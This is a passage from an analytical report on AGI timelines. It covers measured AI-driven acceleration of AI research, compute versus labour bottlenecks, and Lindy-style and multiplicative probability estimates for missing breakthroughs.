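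Hours of agent work and lines of code don't measure progress. The best outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as measured by Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

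*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the speedup came from AI assisting researchers. Globaia reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

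Staff think they have sped up more than this. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had also cited research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

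Even a true fourfold gain for staff wouldn't make research four times as fast, because some of the work doesn't speed up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If people's work takes half of a project's time and waiting for training runs takes the other half, making the people four times as fast makes the project only 1.6 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

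Anthropic has estimated that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it does now to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees, and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. METR's later estimate fits Redwood's guess better, but it doesn't settle which is right, because Anthropic's models also improved between the spring and October, and an index of well-specified tasks may overstate overall progress.

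### Whether chips or ideas set the pace

If experiments need scarce chips, more and better AI researchers will eventually have nothing to run their ideas on. Economists describe this with a formula that combines research compute K and research labour L, whether human or AI, into a total research effort F:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.7, it rises about 4.5-fold, and adding more labour can never raise it past about 5-fold. If σ is close to zero, it hardly rises at all.

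Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily compute can replace people, the more strongly a laboratory should shift towards it. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a laboratory uses about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, AI researchers could still speed up progress a great deal despite a shortage of chips.

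Their second model allows for the growth of frontier models. Instead of raw compute, it uses the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford:

E = x · (research compute) / (compute used to train models)

where x measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still predict what will happen at full size. This time the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but statistically this one is no different from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

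The two models use the same 27 yearly observations but produce opposite results. The second seems closer to the problem of combining ideas, because a laboratory with five times the money still gets only nine full-sized tests if its final runs cost five times as much. But its data are weaker, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed much over the decade.

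The case for a bottleneck also uses evidence from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch's argument that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is about 0.7 in American manufacturing, and that a value this low in AI research would make a purely software-driven acceleration die out. Epoch acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

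One reply is that the formula breaks down over very large changes. The compute available for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-million-fold since 2012, while the number of researchers has grown by perhaps a few thousand. If σ were 0.7, most of that extra compute should have added almost nothing, unless chips were very scarce at the start. Another reply is that researchers can adapt in ways a factory can't. They can design smaller experiments, choose them better, stop failures sooner and write code that gets more from each chip. Agents already write such code well.

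The strongest claim on the optimistic side is that AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or people at all, because each improvement would make the AI researchers better. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives two conditions for this. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and the compute it needs for each task has to fall fast enough. The second condition is

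r = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research input) > 1

Tadepalli's main estimates of yearly logarithmic growth are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research input, so their ratio, r, is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to support the next doubling. The corresponding figure for taking over tasks is 3.45, well above what is needed. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli says that this is not the probability of such an explosion, because the data are too weak to support a probability estimate.

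The efficiency figure is especially uncertain. Tadepalli pools four estimates, one of which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Because Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains since 2012 grow with compute, that estimate puts the growth rate at only 0.09, which would make r about 0.1. This low estimate may be the relevant one, since Tadepalli's model holds the stock of chips fixed. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show that AI researchers would have enough chips to test their ideas.

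Nine economists examined the wider question in the paper "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement". In a July note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that a shortage of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments could end an acceleration early. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these limits, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that the company already has more work worth running than chips to run it on. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the following week Astra-class models used 59% less computing in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity that week. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Anthropic also reports far more new ideas and projects than it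 can pursue, although it names human code review, not chips, as one of its new bottlenecks. A company would rather use chips it has paid for than leave them idle, so the quick switch doesn't show how valuable the substitute experiments were.

### Whether agents' discoveries survive at full size

The method that recovered 97% of the gap in Anthropic's experiment did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Human researchers have the same problem with small tests, and agents may make it worse at first. An agent that tries hundreds of variations against one score will find some that work only on the small model or only on that test. Each variation still has to go through the funnel, and the full-sized tests at the end cost as much as before.

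Improvements to code probably transfer better than new ways of learning. If a faster program gives the same numbers as the old one, the model it trains should be no worse, and engineers can check the speed in a short trial. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time came from this kind of improvement. Such savings make every later test a little faster, but they don't show which ideas work well together.

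METR's result is indirect evidence that some AI-assisted research still works in finished models, because the index measures those rather than small experiments. It can't show whether agents found the crucial ideas or helped people carry out their own. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is encouraging for the near future, when laboratories will also have many more chips.

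Better judgement could help the search more than extra labour. Ten candidate ideas can be combined in 1,023 ways, but if an agent could reliably rule out five bad ideas beforehand, only 31 combinations would remain. Testing all 31 at a tenth of full scale would cost $1.55 billion, well within the budget. An agent that was better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones would also help by raising x in Whitfill and Wu's formula, so that each near-frontier experiment took less compute.

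There is some evidence that this judgement is improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, high-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents produced in August, and people still decided which ideas to scale up.

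## How likely roadblocks are and how long they would last

Nobody can measure how long a missing idea will take to find, so forecasters estimate the delay from the timing of earlier advances, guesses about how much of the work is done, lists of everything that has to go right, or experts' opinions. Their estimates range from a few years to about a thousand, largely because they disagree about how many ideas are missing and how big those ideas are.

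### Waiting for an advance the size of the transformer

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how far back researchers would have to go to change course. He expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. He thinks even LeCun would go back only to the point before language models, so the missing advance would be about as big as the 2017 transformer. A more thorough critic might want an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

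He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Suppose somebody looks at the gap between two advances at a random moment. The fraction of the gap that has already passed, u, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If T years have passed, the whole gap lasts T/u years, so the remaining wait is T/u − T. That is t years or less whenever u is at least T/(t + T), which gives

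P(found within t years) = 1 − T/(t + T) = t/(t + T)

The chance is 25% when t is a third of T and 50% when t equals T. For the transformer, T is 9, so there is a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For deep learning, T is 16, and the chance reaches 25% after five years and four months, which Alexander rounds to five years. The formula has a long tail, with a 10% chance that an advance comparable to the transformer takes more than 81 years.

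Alexander's point is that even people who insist on a new paradigm should take AGI within three to five years seriously. But the answer depends heavily on which earlier advance is the right comparison. His own list of landmarks gives these results:

| Last comparable advance | T in 2026 | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 71% | 83% |
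| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 56% | 71% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 8% | 14% |

The next big advance may also solve a different problem. For example, a design that made training ten times cheaper could matter as much as the transformer and still leave models unable to learn a job. If only half of such advances would fix the problem, the chance of getting one that does within three years falls from 25% to about 14%.

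AGI might need several advances. If they arrive at a steady but unknown rate, the chance of getting k of them within t years is (t/(t + T))^k. Two advances the size of the transformer would then have a 25% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within about 22. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written soon after the first reasoning models, estimates that AGI within three or four years would take at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of those models. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, which must be able to replace people at a competitive cost in more than 95% of economic activity. With T at 2, the chance of four such breakthroughs in the next four years is about 20%.

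### Whether the clock should run in years

*Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) criticises the general form of this rule, which the physicist J. Richard Gott proposed, and argues that it should apply only to things with no identifiable time scale. For example, if every gap between advances lasted exactly ten years, then nine years into a gap, the next advance would be certain to arrive within a year, but the formula would put the chance at 10%.

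The gaps on Alexander's list are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, so they seem to be shrinking. Some of this is probably an illusion, because a recent advance looks bigger than it will in thirty years. Some of it may be real, because far more people now work on AI. If research effort grew by 20% a year, researchers would need about three and a quarter years to match all the effort since 2017. If advances depend on effort rather than elapsed time, the wait for a 50% chance of another one as big as the transformer would then fall from nine years to a little over three.

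On the other hand, later ideas may be harder to find. Alexander thinks that in most fields, growth in the number of researchers roughly offsets this difficulty, so the time between advances stays about constant. Because AI research has grown unusually fast and AI now helps with it, he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait. This bound holds only if ideas in AI aren't also getting harder to find unusually fast.

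An older forecast shows how much the estimate depends on how time is measured. Tom Davidson's method, explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), builds on Laplace's rule of succession. In its simplest form, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(N + 2) chance of success after N failures. If each year from 1956 to 2021 counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, the chance for 2022 is about 1.5%. But the same rule would have given the field's founders an even chance of success in their first year, so Davidson started from a much lower probability, based on how long other ambitious technologies took.

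Davidson then counted attempts in three ways. Counting each calendar year as an attempt gave a central estimate of 4% for AGI by 2036. Counting each 1% increase in total research effort gave 8%, and counting each 1% increase in the largest training run gave 15%. He used no information about how capable AI had become, which he acknowledged as a weakness. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) modifies the rule so that switching from years to days doesn't change the answer. For an event that hasn't happened yet, this version is the same as the Lindy formula. Forecasters who use it still have to decide whether to count years, researchers or chips.

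### Proposals already on the shelf

Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that if scaling stalled, laboratories would need only a few months to try the proposals they already had. He thinks they won't risk a new paradigm until scaling stalls.

This could shorten the delay much more than the formula suggests, because nine years without a replacement for the transformer is weak evidence of difficulty if nobody with enough chips was seriously trying to replace it. Suppose there is an even chance that some existing proposal would work within a year, and that otherwise the laboratories face the Lindy wait with T at 9. The chance of success within three years is then

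0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%

That is two and a half times the Lindy figure alone. The even chance is only an assumption, but there is some reason to think it isn't absurdly high, because about half of the eight techniques examined earlier were in print in close to their modern form by 2016.

A few months still looks optimistic. A full-sized training run can take three months or more, and an unfamiliar method rarely works on the first attempt. A stall might also be hard to recognise. If scores on most tests kept rising while models remained unable to learn a job, laboratories would have little reason to try the methods already proposed.

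### Counting the insights so far

Another approach is to estimate what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, listed the major insights in AI's history and built a model that let users enter their own guess. Epoch AI, in a review of AI forecasts from 2022, describes how it works. The model counts discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, fits a straight line to their number since 1945, and extends that line to the total the user thinks AGI requires. If researchers have found a fraction f of the insights in Y years, then

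years remaining = Y × (1 − f)/f

The field is 81 years old, counting from 1945 to 2026. Somebody who thinks researchers have found 90% of the insights would expect to wait nine more years. At 50% the wait would be 81 years, and at 10% it would be 729 years. The historical count of insights hardly affects the answer, because it cancels out once the user has chosen f. If every value of f is equally likely, the equation becomes Lindy's law again, with T equal to the age of the field.

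With the range of guesses Epoch AI used, the model gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. Epoch AI's staff didn't trust it much, and gave it 3% of the weight when they combined five models. They gave half the weight to a model based on the brain's computing power, which put the chance by 2050 at 47%. The main difference is that the models based on history allow for several breakthroughs nobody has foreseen, while the brain-based model mostly extends trends in compute and efficiency.

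Researchers' direct estimates of the fraction are equally unstable. The economist Robin Hanson asked about 15 experts what fraction of the distance to human ability their own part of AI had covered in the past twenty years. His own guess had been 5–10%, which implies another 180 to 380 years at the same pace. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated his experts' answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020. The same calculation with 107 answers from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers gave 36 years.

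Experience explains part of this difference. In the 2016 survey, the eight people who had spent at least twenty years in their field gave answers implying 142 years to human-level ability, while the answers of those with less than ten years implied 24. Newcomers may have overrated recent progress, but two thirds of all respondents thought progress was speeding up. If it was, the veterans' averages included many slow early years and would have underestimated the pace ahead. The method also assumes that people know where human-level ability lies on the scale. Hanson's survey included language among its subjects, and language models soon improved much faster than these centuries-long estimates implied.

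### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, listed ten things that they thought must all happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
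| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

The product of the ten steps' probabilities is 0.4%. The first two steps, which concern missing ideas, have a joint probability of 24%. The other eight have a joint probability of less than 2%, so the estimate is low mainly because of doubts about robots, chips, costs and politics. An AI that matched a typical person at cognitive tasks but cost $100 an hour and had no body would count as AGI in this report but fail their test.

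The usual objection to forecasts of this kind is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps almost automatically gives a small number. If each of ten steps has a 70% chance, the product is less than 3%. The result can mislead if the forecast ignores alternatives. If every step also had a backup that worked half the time when the first method failed, each step's chance would rise to 85% and the product to about 20%.

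The steps may also succeed or fail together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be an easy one, where each step has a 95% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 45% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 30%, because it is about 60% in the easy world and close to zero in the hard one. A forecaster who multiplies the ten averages would get about 3%, which is too low by a factor of ten.

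Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this problem themselves, saying that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that each probability assumes the previous steps have succeeded. For example, they expect the world to build chip factories much faster once AGI looks close. Their reply is fair in principle, but it is hard to accurately imagine a world in which six unlikely things have already happened. Their 46% for chips and power may well be too low for a world where somebody has already invented AGI and found a cheap way to run it.

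The lowest figure, 16% for running costs, depends on their estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. The 10^15 used earlier in this report to illustrate Byrnes's argument is at least 100,000 times lower. Raising the 16% to 80% would multiply the result by five, to only 2%.

### What surveys and current forecasts say

Survey researchers rarely ask how likely it is that AGI needs a new idea. The AAAI survey came close, and over three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would be enough, as Fortune (2025) reported. Those respondents may not expect a long delay, though, because the missing part could be small. Hassabis has put the odds that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs at about even. In a 2023 talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his warnings about AI, guessed that superintelligence would take zero to two more breakthroughs as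 big as the transformer.

Most forecasts give only a date, which combines the chance of a roadblock, its length and everything else that could cause a delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects the main ones. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Their median for the full automation of all jobs, which sounds like much the same thing, was 2116. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its definition of AGI is easier to meet than those in most surveys.

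Sarma and colleagues also mention that forecasters have long put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. The 2047 estimate fits that pattern, since 2047 was 24 years away when the estimate was made, but the Metaculus estimate no longer does.

It is too early to check most of these dates, but a related forecast has already been tested. The RAND study cites a 2025 survey to show how widely experts disagree. A quarter of the experts surveyed gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven of the hardest problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave a 30% chance. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the proof by Alpöge and Claude, described earlier, came well before that deadline. The proof is weaker evidence about work that no program can check.

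Sarma and colleagues sort views on when AGI will arrive partly by what people think is missing. Those who expect scaling to be enough mostly predict AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think deep learning is a sound foundation but needs further ideas predict anything from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. LeCun, who is in the second group, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

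Even detailed models can't remove this disagreement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's model moved its median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years. These changes altered the group's views more than all the new evidence since April 2025.

### The case for a long delay

A long delay is most plausible if intelligence depends on many separate ideas and researchers have found only a few of them. Tsvi argues this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with fellow AI risk researcher Abram Demski. Evolution found the ideas behind the human mind by trying an enormous variety of designs over a very long time and testing each by how well the whole creature learned and lived. AI researchers have nothing like that search. They mostly test systems on tasks people already know how to score, and Tsvi doubts that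 steady progress on such tasks means progress on truly new ones will follow.

He gives three reasons to think today's designs lack important ideas. They do poorly on novel problems, they need far more data than people do, and a person who knew everything a language model knows would do much more with it. Mathematical results from 2026 weaken the first and third reasons. Demski himself complained in the debate that models asked to prove a new theorem would usually slip in a basic logical error. A year or so later, models were proving famous theorems. Demski also cites experiments in which small transformers, trained on about as much language as a child hears, reached roughly GPT-2's level after some design changes and repeated passes over the data. That makes the need for data look less fundamental, although GPT-2 was a very limited model.

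Another participant in the debate, Mateusz, compared the search for AGI to a game of whack-a-mole. Whenever somebody names a weakness of language models, an optimist can suggest a fix, but after enough rounds one should expect further weaknesses that nobody has named. Demski answered that researchers can keep trying, since a failed experiment wastes only time and money. He added that they don't have to fix everything themselves, because AI can take over once it is good enough at AI research. He pointed out that laboratories had already changed course twice in a few years, first with chat training in 2022 and then with reasoning models in 2024.

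Demski's reply shows that the process should end eventually, but not that it will end soon. If AGI needed ten more modest fixes, each took a year, and each became visible only after the previous one worked, the delay would be ten years even without a major roadblock. An AI doing the research could shorten this only if it found and tested fixes much faster than people can.

For some of the missing abilities, the tests may be slow. The most direct way to test whether a system can learn a job over six months is to let it try for six months. Ten rounds of improvement would then take five years, no matter how many AI researchers or chips a laboratory had. Simulations and shorter tests could speed this up, but as with small models, researchers would first have to show that they predict the real result.

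Compute may also stop growing so quickly. If OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026 grew 2.5 times a year, the recent pace of AI spending, it would reach almost $2 trillion in 2030. When growth slows, laboratories won't be able to try old ideas at new scales as quickly. A major idea that hasn't been found by then could take longer to find than the Lindy formula suggests.

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes a broader comparison with other sciences by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He notes that Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and physicists first detected them in 2015. Controlled fusion has seemed about forty years away for more than sixty years. Brooks suspected in 2018 that human-level AI would take hundreds of years.

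However, he chose slow examples. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and had a working reactor four years later. The same AI Impacts list names two tasks that researchers had worked on for decades without success: answering open-ended questions and handling objects with a robot arm. Language models have since become very good at the first, while robots still have trouble with the second. Some problems that have gone unsolved for decades can therefore be solved quickly, but others may not be.

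### A worked example with three possibilities

A forecaster can combine these views by giving some probability to each kind of roadblock. Suppose there is a 40% chance that no idea is missing, a 40% chance of a minor roadblock that takes two years to clear, and a 20% chance of a major one. For the major roadblock, assume the Lindy wait with T at 16, as for an advance the size of deep learning. The chance that all the necessary ideas are in hand within five years is

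0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20 × 5/(5 + 16) ≈ 85%

A more sceptical forecaster might give the same three possibilities 20%, 30% and 50%. The result is then about 62%. These weights are illustrations, since no survey or model supplies reliable ones, but they show which disagreements matter most:

| Ideas in hand within | Weights of 40, 40 and 20 | Weights of 20, 30 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41% | 23% |
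| 2 years | 82% | 56% |
| 5 years | 85% | 62% |
| 10 years | 88% | 69% |
| 20 years | 91% | 78% |

Both forecasters put the chance of having the ideas after two years, when the minor roadblock clears, at 50%. The optimist's estimate reaches 90% after 16 years, but the sceptic's takes 64. Two people can therefore agree on the median date and still disagree about whether to plan for a delay of several decades.

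None of these figures is the probability of AGI. Having the ideas in hand means somebody has found them and shown they can work. A laboratory would still have to pick them out, combine them, get them to work at full scale and pay for the training run. If that took two years, AGI within five years would require the ideas within three, which lowers the two results to about 83% and 58%. Wars, regulation or a chip shortage could lower them further.

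The probability of a major roadblock also has to account for every gap. Continual learning, long-range planning and learning without a checker could each turn out to need an undiscovered idea. If each had a 20% chance of needing one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one major roadblock would be 49%, close to the sceptic's figure. To keep the total at 20%, each gap could have only about a 7% chance. The gaps probably aren't independent, though, because a system that could learn from months of experience might also learn to plan. One discovery might then remove several roadblocks.
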